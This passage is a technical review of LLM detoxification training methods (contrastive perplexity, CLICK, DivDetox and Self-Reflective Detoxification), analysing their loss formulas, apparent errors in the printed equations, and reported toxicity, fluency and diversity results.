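The neutral similarities add up to 1.271 and the toxic ones to 0.386. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is $1.271 / 1.657 \approx 0.77$ and the loss is about 0.27. Klein and Nabi used $\alpha$ values of 1.0 and 1.1. The higher value would raise the loss here only to 0.29.

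Training can lower this loss in two ways. If the toxic version moves from 11 to 15, the loss drops to 0.02. If the neutral versions move from 8 and 12 to 9 and 11, closer to their mean, it drops to 0.20. So the loss also rewards making the neutral versions equally predictable, which has no obvious connection with toxicity. Klein and Nabi argue that a mean is a more stable target than any single paraphrase, which might be unusual.

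The exponential also gives more weight to toxic versions closer to the prototype. In the example, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the toxic version at 11 as to the one at 14. Once a toxic sentence is five or six points away from the prototype, it has almost no influence. Rafailov and colleagues' unconstrained baseline had no such safeguard.

### Three oddities in the printed formula

The temperature has no effect on the loss. The factor $1/\tau$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, and the loss in the example is 0.27 for any $\tau$. Yet Klein and Nabi searched over values from 0.1 to 1.5 and settled on 0.1 and 0.2, so they presumably expected it to matter. Many contrastive losses put the temperature inside the exponent, which would make each term here $\exp(-|\phi(x) - c|/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss in the example would then be about 0.00005,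 and toxic sentences even one point away from the prototype would have almost no effect on training.

The loss is also the same whether a toxic sentence's perplexity is above or below the prototype. Suppose the toxic version at 11 had a perplexity of 9 instead. Its distance from the prototype would still be 1, but training would lower its perplexity further, making the toxic sentence more likely.

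It is hard to tell how often this happens. Harmful and benign text overlap heavily in perplexity. For the SafeNLP statements, Hosseini and colleagues report a mean log-perplexity under GPT-2 of 3.45 for benign statements and 3.67 for harmful ones, with standard deviations of about 1.1. If both distributions are roughly normal, a random harmful statement has a lower perplexity than a random benign one about 44% of the time. But these statements aren't versions of one another, and Klein and Nabi's held-out data looks more favorable. Before detoxification, Mistral 7B, the model they used for most of their tests, had a perplexity of 5.04 on the toxic sentences and 3.03 on the neutral ones. Most toxic versions therefore probably start with a higher perplexity than the prototype, so training pushes them in the right direction.

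With only one neutral version, the prototype is simply that sentence's perplexity. Its similarity is then always at the maximum, and there is no separate mean to hold it in place. With one toxic version as well, and $\alpha = 1$, the loss reduces to

$$-\log \sigma\big(|\phi(x_{\text{toxic}}) - \phi(x_{\text{neutral}})|\big)$$

Training lowers this loss by moving the two perplexities apart, whichever is higher. The loss has the same form as those of COUNT and DPO, but it uses an absolute difference in perplexity instead of a signed difference in log-probability. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and corrects them, whereas this loss would widen the gap in the wrong direction. A larger set of neutral versions doesn't remove the problem, though their mean perplexity is less likely to be unusually high than the perplexity of a single sentence.

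The paper's pseudocode repeats the same formula, but the code Klein and Nabi released may compute something different, for example by putting the temperature inside the exponent. These oddities are in the formula as published and may not have affected the trained models.

### Results on Mistral

Klein and Nabi trained Mistral 7B for one pass through the data, using a low-rank method like the QLoRA that Li and colleagues used. Training took about an hour and a half on a single GPU, and they repeated it with five random seeds. They got the best results with five neutral and five toxic versions of each sentence, or with two or three neutral and seven or eight toxic ones.

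For the test, the model continued the harmful SafeNLP statements with up to 128 tokens. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, scored each continuation. Klein and Nabi also measured the embedding similarity between the continuation and the prompt, to catch outputs that are clean only because they are trivial or random. Very low similarity is a warning sign, and so is very high similarity, which can mean the model is copying the prompt. Similarity doesn't measure semantic fidelity here, because a continuation doesn't have to repeat what the prompt said.

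Training reduced Mistral's toxicity from 33.1% to 4.3%, and the similarity of its output to the prompt fell from 0.48 to 0.40. GPT-3.5 scored 3.4% and 0.53 on the same test. Mistral's toxicity fell by at least 80% for each of the 13 groups. It was highest for prompts about women, both before training (53%) and after (7%).

The result might be worse than 4.3% in wider use, for two reasons. First, the test prompts come from the same dataset as the training sentences, cover the same 13 groups and were generated by the same model. Klein and Nabi didn't test prompts from anywhere else. Second, Hosseini and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers usually miss this implicit kind of harm. In one published example, the prompt is a joke that insults Mexico's Olympic record. The original Mistral's reply agrees with the joke. The trained model's reply, that Mexico isn't known for having many people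 involved in these activities, contains no abuse but still accepts the premise.

In another example, the prompt expresses someone's suspicion that a Mexican coworker is a drug dealer and a thief. The trained model's answer is that it isn't sure whether he is either. Klein and Nabi see this as a tendency to question the assumptions in a prompt, whereas the original model mostly accepts and elaborates on them. The answer is an improvement, but it consists almost entirely of words from the prompt.

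### Effects on predictability and diversity

Klein and Nabi checked how training affected the model's language by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and on held-out sets with different proportions of toxic sentences.

| Text | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B + CP |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 7.20 | 7.27 |
| Held-out set, no toxic sentences | 3.03 | 3.59 |
| Half toxic | 4.33 | 6.53 |
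| Three quarters toxic | 4.78 | 7.43 |
| All toxic | 5.04 | 7.94 |

Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 1%, so the training did little damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity on toxic sentences rose by 58%, which was the intended effect. The gap between purely toxic and purely neutral text more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.4.

Perplexity on the neutral sentences also rose, by 18%, although Klein and Nabi say the aim is to lower it. This can happen because the loss depends only on differences between perplexities, so adding 100 to every perplexity in the worked example leaves the loss at 0.27. DPO has the same weakness, but its loss at least compares the model with the reference model on each text. In CP, only the short training and the small number of trainable weights limit the drift.

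These figures all come from fixed texts, so none of them measures the fluency of what the model writes. Diversity is the only automatic measure of quality that Klein and Nabi computed from the model's output alone. They also trained Mistral 7B Instruct, the version already tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxicity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
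| Mistral 7B + CP | 4.3% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.9% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct + CP | 2.8% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Klein and Nabi conclude that diversity is largely unaffected. That is fair for the base model, whose Dist-3 rose, but not for the instruction-tuned model, which lost half of its Dist-1 and a quarter of its Dist-2. Longer answers may explain some of that loss, since Dist-1 tends to fall as a text gets longer and common words recur, but they don't report the lengths.

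CP barely changed the base model's scores on ten benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The largest drop was three percentage points, on the trivia test TriviaQA. Mistral 7B Instruct with CP scored 0.51 on TriviaQA, far below the original base model's 0.71. Klein and Nabi don't report the instruction-tuned model's scores before CP, so this gap doesn't show that CP erased any knowledge. Instruction tuning may have caused most of the difference, or none of it. Their conclusion that the drops are minor for this model also lacks a proper baseline.

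Klein and Nabi plotted Mistral's internal representations of toxic and neutral sentences with t-SNE, which compresses long vectors into two dimensions. The two kinds of sentence were mixed together before training and formed separate clusters afterward. t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps, but the result fits Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that a model keeps the features it needs to separate good text from bad.

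### Neutral text alone and toxic text alone

In the paper's most informative experiment, Klein and Nabi removed half of the data. They trained one Mistral model only to lower the perplexity of the neutral versions and another only to raise the perplexity of the toxic ones. They also varied the number of versions in the full method.

| Training | Toxicity | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.48 |
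| Neutral versions only | 65.1% | 0.77 |
| Toxic versions only | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| CP, one neutral and one toxic | 17.2% ± 6.8 | 0.50 |
| CP, seven neutral and seven toxic | 4.3% ± 2.1 | 0.33 |
| CP, chosen set sizes | 4.3% ± 1.0 | 0.40 |

Training only on clean text nearly doubled the model's toxicity. Klein and Nabi attribute this to the model increasingly repeating its prompts, which are all harmful in this test. The sharp rise in similarity supports their explanation. The model may have learned to copy its prompts without learning anything about hostility.

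They don't explain why this training leads to copying. It may be partly because they sampled text at a temperature of 0.1 (unrelated to $\tau$), at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Text generated this way tends to repeat itself, and training that makes the model more confident could make the repetition worse. Training on clean text alone made GPT-2 less toxic in Gehman and colleagues' experiment, which used whole web documents, so the result for Mistral may be specific to short paraphrases.

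Training only against the toxic versions produced a perfect toxicity score, but the model no longer wrote meaningful text, only sequences of single characters. As in Rafailov and colleagues' baseline, nothing limited how far training could lower the probability of the rejected text.

Choosing a model by toxicity alone or similarity alone would lead to the wrong choice. The model with the lowest toxicity writes single characters, and the one with the highest similarity repeats harmful prompts. Since copying inflates similarity, a higher similarity score is not always better, and CP's drop in similarity from 0.48 to 0.40 could partly come from less copying.

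The full method needs both the neutral and the toxic versions. The neutral versions serve as the reference from which training pushes the toxic ones away, and the exponential removes the benefit of pushing them much further once they are distant. The toxic versions keep the model from improving its loss simply by becoming more confident about everything, because that would lower their perplexity too.

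Using several versions per sentence also helped a great deal, up to a point. A single neutral and a single toxic version left toxicity at 17.2%, with a large spread between runs. With only one of each, the printed formula has no separate mean to hold the neutral sentence in place, and one unusual sentence can reverse the direction of the push, which might explain the spread. But the single-pair model also trained on far less text than a model that sees ten versions in all. Klein and Nabi didn't train it for longer to compensate, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than from comparing sets. Going up to seven of each didn't reduce toxicity further and lowered similarity to 0.33.

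### Comparison with DPO, PPO and SimPO

Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral with three established methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, and here a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model.

| Method | Toxicity | Similarity to prompt | Training time relative to CP |
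|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 28.3% ± 2.9 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9% ± 3.7 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| DPO | 7.4% ± 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| CP | 4.3% ± 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

CP has the lowest toxicity and the shortest training time, and its output stays closer to the prompt than DPO's or PPO's. Its advantage over DPO is modest, though, because the gap of three percentage points is about as large as the spread between DPO's own runs.

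It also seems to depend on the sets, since DPO's 7.4% is well below the 17.2% that CP reached with one pair per sentence. Klein and Nabi don't say how many pairs DPO received for each sentence. That number could decide the comparison, because DPO can also learn from several toxic texts if each is paired with the clean one.

SimPO's result is the most surprising, because its loss is closely related to CP's. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), SimPO defines the reward for a text as its log-probability divided by its length and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The log-probability per token is minus the logarithm of perplexity, so the reward can be written as

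$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\beta \log \phi(y)$$

and the loss on a pair as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\phi(y_l)}{\phi(y_w)} - \gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen text should win. SimPO therefore also trains the model to separate good from bad text by perplexity. It uses the ratio of the two perplexities where CP uses their distance, and unlike CP's printed formula it always pushes in the right direction. There is no obvious reason for such a loss to leave toxicity at 28.3%, only five points below the untrained model.

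The settings are a likely explanation. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen warn that earlier comparisons may have underrated preference methods by tuning them poorly. They also warn that the best learning rate differs between methods and strongly affects the results. Klein and Nabi describe a search over set sizes and temperatures for CP, but no comparable search for the other three. If SimPO ran at an unsuitable learning rate, it may have barely trained, which would also explain why its similarity stayed at 0.46, near the original 0.48. This doubt is weaker for DPO and PPO, which both clearly had an effect.

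CP also did best when a language model judged the outputs. Klein and Nabi gave a version of Qwen 2.5 7B the continuations from six models, in random order, and had it choose the best for harmlessness and coherence with the prompt. It chose the CP model's continuation 31.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The other results make it doubtful that toxicity had much effect on its choices. An untrained Llama 2 came second with 22.1%, although it is among the more toxic models in the study and tends to repeat its prompts. The DPO model got 13.1%, no more than the original Mistral (13.3%), whose toxicity was over four times as high. PPO came last with 7.2%, and SimPO wasn't included.

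### Other models, and rewriting their output

Klein and Nabi also applied CP to Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B. After training, Llama 2's similarity to the prompt fell to 0.24, which is low but well above the 0.08 of the Mistral model that wrote single characters. Some of that drop must be an improvement, because the original model often repeated its prompts. The score alone doesn't show whether the output still made sense, and finding out would require reading Llama 2's continuations. DistilGPT-2, a small model with no detoxification, also scored 0.24, possibly by writing ordinary sentences that drifted off the subject.

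The trained model can also detoxify another model's output. The other model continues the harmful prompt and Mistral 7B Instruct with CP rewrites the result, so developers can use it with models whose weights they can't change. With continuations from the original Mistral 7B, 24.1% of the final texts were toxic when an ordinary Mistral 7B Instruct did the rewriting, compared with 9.9% when the CP version did. Similarity to the prompt was slightly higher with CP (0.44 against 0.40), so the improvement doesn't seem to come from discarding content.

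Rewriting a model's output reduces toxicity less than training the model itself, which brought the same Mistral down to 4.3%. The results also depend heavily on the source text. With Llama 2 as the source, 23.2% of the rewritten texts were still toxic and similarity was 0.67, compared with 16.6% and 0.54 for Falcon 7B. The rewriter may stay too close to the prompts that Llama 2 copied, much as BART did with the toxic sentences in ParaDetox. Klein and Nabi tested the ordinary rewriter only on Mistral's output, so how much CP contributes for the other sources is unknown.

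The rewrites are also much longer than the trained model's own continuations. In one example, the text quotes a child who says she hates Mexicans, and the rewriter changes "hate" to "dislike" and adds a few sentences about not judging a whole group by one person. Its version of the Olympic joke praises Mexico's athletes at length but treats the joke's claim that they all come from the United States as fact.

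## DivDetox: several toxic continuations for each safe one

Klein and Nabi generated their toxic versions with Vicuna, whichever model they were training. Wehner and Fritz generated the toxic text with the model they were training, but many of their pairs probably had little contrast. DivDetox, a 2025 method, instead prompts the model being trained for harmful text, whereas an earlier method, CLICK, used ordinary sampling. DivDetox then trains the model on several toxic continuations of each prompt at once.

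### CLICK: pairs matched by likelihood

In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) trained BlenderBot, a 365-million-parameter chatbot, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot into unsafe replies. BlenderBot wrote 20 replies to each prompt, and a classifier labeled them safe or toxic. About 5 of the 20 were toxic, so there were usually enough replies of each kind to make several pairs.

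CLICK pairs each toxic reply with a safe one that is slightly less probable. Suppose BlenderBot writes six replies, ranked from most to least probable, and the second, third and fifth are toxic. CLICK pairs the second and third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. It leaves out the first reply, which is already more probable than every toxic one. It also avoids safe replies that are far less probable than the toxic one, because these tend to be less fluent and training would make the model more likely to produce them.

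The loss on a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma + \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

With the margin $\gamma$ set to 20, the contrastive loss has a constant gradient with respect to the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities until the safe reply is $e^{20}$ times as probable as the toxic one. Beyond that point, the gradient is zero. For replies of 20 tokens, this ratio averages a factor of about 2.7 per token. Training uses no reference model, but the cutoff and an ordinary loss on safe conversations limit how far the model drifts from its starting point.

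| Training | Prompts with a toxic reply (out of 25) | Output perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conversations only | 45.0% | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CLICK | 8.4% | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| CLICK, random safe reply | 10.5% | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| CLICK, least probable safe reply | 20.0% | 7.37 | 0.52 |
| CLICK, second round of training | 5.6% | 7.71 | 0.47 |

CLICK reduced toxicity far more than unlikelihood training did, at almost the same perplexity. Pairing replies by likelihood worked only slightly better than pairing them at random, but choosing the least probable safe reply more than doubled the toxicity. A second round of training on new samples from the trained model lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent. The classifier that labeled the training data apparently also scored the results, but human judges also rated CLICK's replies less toxic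 than those of five rival methods and about as fluent.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of pairs per prompt from one to five. More pairs lowered perplexity but generally did not lower toxicity. DivDetox, by contrast, is based on the idea that several toxic texts per prompt detoxify a model better than one.

### Prompting the model for its own toxic text

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples*, collected one safe and seven toxic continuations for each of 500 prompts. The model writes the safe continuation from the prompt alone. For the toxic ones, the model also receives an instruction to write a particular kind of harmful text, along with a few examples.

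The instructions cover 11 categories of harm from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The categories include violent crime, hate, self-harm, privacy violations, and unqualified medical or legal advice. "Toxic" therefore has a wider meaning here than in the other studies, because it includes dangerous advice even when the wording is polite.

The categories are meant to counter the narrow range of machine-written toxicity. With a single general instruction, Pythia-1.4B (a small open model) produced about 6,400 toxic responses, more than a third of them hateful. With the 11 instructions it produced about 14,100, and categories that had been nearly empty, such as weapons, filled up.

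Two classifiers, the Perspective API and Llama Guard 2, then check every continuation. Llama Guard 2 is a safety classifier from Meta that classifies a continuation, together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues add 0.5 to the Perspective score if Llama Guard 2 flags the continuation as unsafe, which gives a label between 0 and 1.5. Safe continuations must have a label of 0.1 or less, and toxic ones 0.5 or more. A politely worded continuation with a Perspective score of 0.05 therefore still counts as toxic if Llama Guard 2 flags it.

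Neither classifier checks whether a continuation makes sense. In the published example, the prompt is "Why would I go on a game" and the safe continuation begins "with these people?", followed by someone telling the speaker that they are not a child. Training makes this continuation more likely because it is harmless, even though it is barely coherent.

### One safe text against several toxic ones

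DivDetox builds on DPO, in which the reward of a text is $r(y) = \beta\,h(y)$, where $h(y)$ is its log-ratio. Without its extra weights, the DivDetox loss for one safe text $y_w$ and $m$ toxic texts $y_{l,1}, \dots, y_{l,m}$ is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{r(y_w)/\tau}}{e^{r(y_w)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(y_{l,i})/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into shares that add up to one. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the temperature $\tau$ to 1. With these settings and a single toxic text, the formula is exactly the DPO loss.

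Rafailov and colleagues had already extended DPO to rankings of any length, using the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) applied the version with one preferred item and several dispreferred ones to product recommendation.

In this loss, each toxic text's share also determines how strongly training pushes it down. Here is a made-up case with three toxic texts:

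| Text | Log-ratio | Reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +10 | 1.0 | 0.464 |
| Toxic A | −30 | −3.0 | 0.009 |
| Toxic B | −10 | −1.0 | 0.063 |
| Toxic C | +10 | 1.0 | 0.464 |

The loss is $-\log 0.464 \approx 0.77$. Toxic C has become more likely since training began, so it receives over seven times the push of B and about 55 times that of A. But three separate DPO pairs, each with the same safe text, would have a similar effect, with weights of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50 for A, B and C. The softmax concentrates somewhat more on C, but most of what DivDetox adds to DPO may be the extra toxic texts.

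DivDetox also weights the rewards by text and by token. Each toxic text's reward is multiplied by its label, so a text that both classifiers flag counts for more than a text that only one flags. The token weights come from a small network that learns to predict a text's toxicity from its weighted tokens. Unlikelihood training penalizes the harmless words in a toxic text along with the toxic ones, and the token weights are meant to prevent this.

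DivDetox also keeps the model near its starting point in two ways. It adds an explicit penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and it trains only the neurons' value vectors, freezing all other weights. Training Pythia-1.4B took 84 seconds on two consumer GPUs and used about half as much memory as DPO.

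### The reward as printed

The paper prints the reward differently from DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, while Zhao and colleagues print a ratio of logarithms:

$$\beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This difference reverses the direction of training, so a model trained on the printed formula would learn to make safe text less likely. Suppose a safe and a toxic text both start with a log-probability of −40, and training moves the safe one to −38 and the toxic one to −50. This is the desired change, and with one toxic text the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26. Under the printed formula, the reward is $0.1 \times 38/40 = 0.095$ for the safe text and $0.1 \times 50/40 = 0.125$ for the toxic one. Because the toxic text has the higher reward, the loss rises slightly, to 0.71.

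The trained models became much less toxic, so the code presumably doesn't compute the loss as printed. The logarithm is in the right place in the paper's own statement of ordinary DPO and in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the same kind of loss. The public repository, SAINLP's *DivDetox*, has a script for this training step, but its instructions don't give the formula.

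Two other details look like mistakes. The KL penalty has a minus sign, which would encourage the model to drift. The softmax also weights the safe text in the denominator but not in the numerator. If that weight is the safe text's label, which is at most 0.1, the fraction can exceed one and the loss never levels off.

### Results on Pythia and Llama

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. The table shows two of their five main models, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The Llama Guard 2 column gives the percentage of prompts with at least one unsafe continuation. AURA, an earlier method, dampens neurons associated with toxicity without further training.

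| Model | Method | Expected max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Unsafe (Llama Guard 2) | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 35.3 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | AURA | 27.3 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 17.1 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 24.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | DivDetox | 9.6 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 34.7 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Meta's instruction tuning | 27.7 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
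| Llama-3-8B | AURA | 21.8 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 28.9 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | DivDetox | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

DivDetox nearly eliminated continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5, and perplexity and diversity hardly changed. The largest loss of diversity was in Pythia-1.4B's Dist-1, which fell from 0.93 to 0.91. Perspective and Llama Guard 2 were also used to select the training data, but evaluation with GPT-4o, which was not, showed a similar improvement. GPT-4o classified 25.0% of Pythia's original continuations as unsafe, compared with 10.5% after DPO and 4.7% after DivDetox. For Llama, the figures were 22.7%, 19.8% and 4.0%.

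The large gap between DPO and DivDetox on Llama is partly due to the setup. Zhao and colleagues ran DPO with LoRA on the two largest models in the main comparison, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, and DPO worked poorly only on these two. LoRA is a low-rank method like QLoRA, which had left BLOOM more toxic than full training did. On Pythia-2.8B, where DPO did not use LoRA, it reached an expected maximum toxicity of 14.4, against 13.0 for DivDetox, and GPT-4o rated the two almost equal (7.1% and 7.0% unsafe).

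Tests of general ability showed little damage, but the small models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU had little room to fall because they were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama's MMLU score, which is more informative, fell from 66.3% to 65.9%.

### How much the extra toxic texts add

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of DivDetox one at a time from the training of Pythia-1.4B to find out which ones matter. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the model answers harmful questions.

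| Version | Expected max. toxicity | Unsafe (Llama Guard 2) | Output perplexity | Expected max. toxicity, questions | Unsafe, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivDetox | 9.6 | 6.5 | 24.7 | 6.1 | 42.7 |
| One toxic text per prompt | 15.3 | 9.3 | 28.8 | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| No token weights | 10.4 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 7.2 | 46.0 |
| No weights for whole texts | 8.5 | 5.2 | 24.7 | 8.0 | 43.8 |
| One general instruction | 9.9 | 7.2 | 21.8 | 9.7 | 45.2 |
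| No KL term, all weights trained | 5.9 | 5.1 | 44.6 | 5.1 | 41.0 |

Of the parts meant to improve detoxification, the number of toxic texts paired with each safe one matters most. Using one instead of seven raises expected maximum toxicity from 9.6 to 15.3, not far below DPO's 17.1, and also worsens perplexity. But as in Klein and Nabi's comparison of sets with single pairs, the single-text version was trained on less data, with 500 toxic texts instead of 3,500. A fairer test would give DPO the same 3,500 texts as separate pairs, or give the single-text version seven times as many prompts.

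CLICK's result suggests that the amount of data is at least part of the explanation. CLICK used all the prompts from a large dialogue dataset, so one pair per prompt may already have given it enough toxic examples. DivDetox had only 500 prompts, so each extra continuation probably helped more.

Varying the categories, by contrast, made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts. Seven toxic texts from a single general instruction gave an expected maximum toxicity of 9.9, almost the same as with the 11 categories. The categories helped more on harmful questions, where toxicity was 6.1 with them and 9.7 with the general instruction, which makes sense because those questions cover a wider range of harms.

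The weights had smaller effects. Removing the weights for whole texts lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but raised it on the questions. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to RealToxicityPrompts, but the differences are small and they don't report repeated runs.

### Safety traded against fluency

As the last row of the table shows, removing the KL term and letting every weight change lowered expected maximum toxicity from 9.6 to 5.9, but it also raised output perplexity from 24.7 to 44.6, making the text far less predictable. The 3.7-point drop in toxicity is small compared with the 25.7 points that full DivDetox had already removed.

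Zhao and colleagues removed both safeguards at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one protects fluency. The damage also didn't extend to the harmful questions, where perplexity was 9.8 with or without the safeguards. The trained model may have drifted mostly on the kind of prompt it saw in training, though nobody has tested this.

### Does the toxic text have to be the model's own?

Zhao and colleagues argue that each model has its own kind of toxicity, because each learned from different text. To test this, they trained Pythia-1.4B on toxic continuations from other models, using the same prompts and procedure.

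| Source of the toxic texts | Expected max. toxicity | Unsafe (Llama Guard 2) | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B itself | 9.6 | 6.5 | 24.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.9 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.6 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 13.9 | 7.7 | 26.2 |

Pythia-1.4B's own toxic text worked best, but text from the other models still achieved 83% to 89% of the reduction in expected maximum toxicity. The results also don't fit the explanation very well, because toxic samples from Pythia-6.9B did slightly worse than Llama's. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so Pythia-6.9B's samples should have suited Pythia-1.4B better.

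A mismatch between the two halves of the data may be a better explanation. If Pythia writes the safe text and another model writes the toxic text, the trained model can learn to tell them apart by style as well as by harm. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong effect of this kind when training models with DPO to resist harmful requests. In the best version, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen text and the worst as the rejected text. The resulting Llama 3.1 8B gave a fully harmful answer to 16% of 100 test requests. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen text and Llama wrote the rejected text, the figure was 56%.

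With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen texts from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial cues. They tried matching lengths, cleaning up formatting and matching the relevance of the answers, but none of this solved the problem, and they couldn't identify the cues. The GPT-4o pairs also didn't go through the reward model, so their labels may have been less reliable.

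One of their comparisons suggests that the mismatch matters more than the outside source. They got 27% with an existing dataset, where related models had written both halves of each pair and people had chosen between them. Keeping the preferred answers but replacing the rejected ones with Llama's own raised the figure to 64%. Lee and colleagues' continuation pairs, in which GPT-2 wrote both halves, also worked on many other models.

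*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence about the chosen half alone. It compares two kinds of refusal as the chosen text when training a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The model assigned low probability to human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on refusals the model wrote itself avoided both problems. The report describes this comparison only briefly and gives no figures.

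Developers of other models have mixed their sources anyway. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety pairs drawn from five open models, as well as pairs in which the rejected text is a refusal of a harmless request. That data is for training reward models, which have to score text from many sources, so a mixture may suit them better.

The clearest evidence that outside text can work comes from *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, then generated text by favoring words to which the original model gave a higher probability than the copy did. Ordinary fine-tuning on this clean text also detoxified three larger models. On ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups covered in the toxic copy's training, toxicity probability fell from 58% to 29% for Llama 2 7B and from 78% to 28% for OPT-6.7B. But Llama's diversity (Dist-2) also fell, from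 0.42 to 0.24, and its MMLU score fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. At a lower learning rate, Llama kept most of its diversity, but its toxicity probability fell only to 55%.

### Harmful questions and models that are already tuned

In DivDetox's second test, the models gave five answers to each of 2,500 questions from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, such as how to steal a neighbor's pet. Across the five main models, toxicity probability measured by the Perspective API fell by 97% to 99%, but the share of questions with at least one answer that Llama Guard 2 rated unsafe fell by only 19% to 32%. For Pythia-1.4B, the Perspective figure fell from 17.8% to 0.3%, and the Llama Guard 2 figure from 53.0% to 42.7%. Perspective mostly misses polite answers that help with something harmful, because it scores them without the question.

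The results were better when GPT-4o rated the answers, with the unsafe share falling from 47.6% for the original Pythia to 8.7% after DivDetox. Part of the difference comes from how unsafe answers were counted. The GPT-4o figure is the share of individual answers rated unsafe, while the Llama Guard 2 figure is the share of questions with at least one unsafe answer out of five. Even so, DivDetox seems to be much better at removing hostile language than at stopping a model from answering harmful questions. On the Llama Guard 2 measure, Meta's own instruction tuning did slightly better on these questions (37.8% unsafe) than DivDetox did on the same base model (39.6%).

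Zhao and colleagues also applied DivDetox to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained. Expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 27.7 to 9.5, but output perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.2. On the harmful questions, perplexity rose from 3.5 to 5.3, while the share with an unsafe answer fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. The base model had shown no such loss of fluency. One possible reason for the difference is that instruction tuning had made the Instruct model's output very regular, and training on loose sentence continuations partly undid this.

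Llama-2-13B, the largest model tested, kept its fluency, but its expected maximum toxicity fell by 38%, from 34.1 to 21.1, compared with 71% for Llama-3-8B.

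## Self-Reflective Detoxification: a model that writes its own pairs

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), which detects toxic text as a model continues a prompt, then has the same model write a clean version. DivDetox, by contrast, asks a model for toxic text directly. Building the pairs for SRD requires no crowd workers or separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues applied SRD to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

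### From a listed word to a training pair

The method has four steps before training:

1. Listing signal words: the model continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts, then rereads its continuations and marks the expressions it considers toxic. The words it marks most often become its signal list.
2. Checking words: the model continues a new set of prompts, and a program compares each new word with the list. If the word isn't there, generation carries on.
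3. Checking meaning: a listed word interrupts generation, and the same model has to answer yes or no to whether the text so far is toxic, harmful or offensive.
4. Rewriting: after a yes, the model rewrites the text. The original becomes the rejected text and the rewrite becomes the chosen text.

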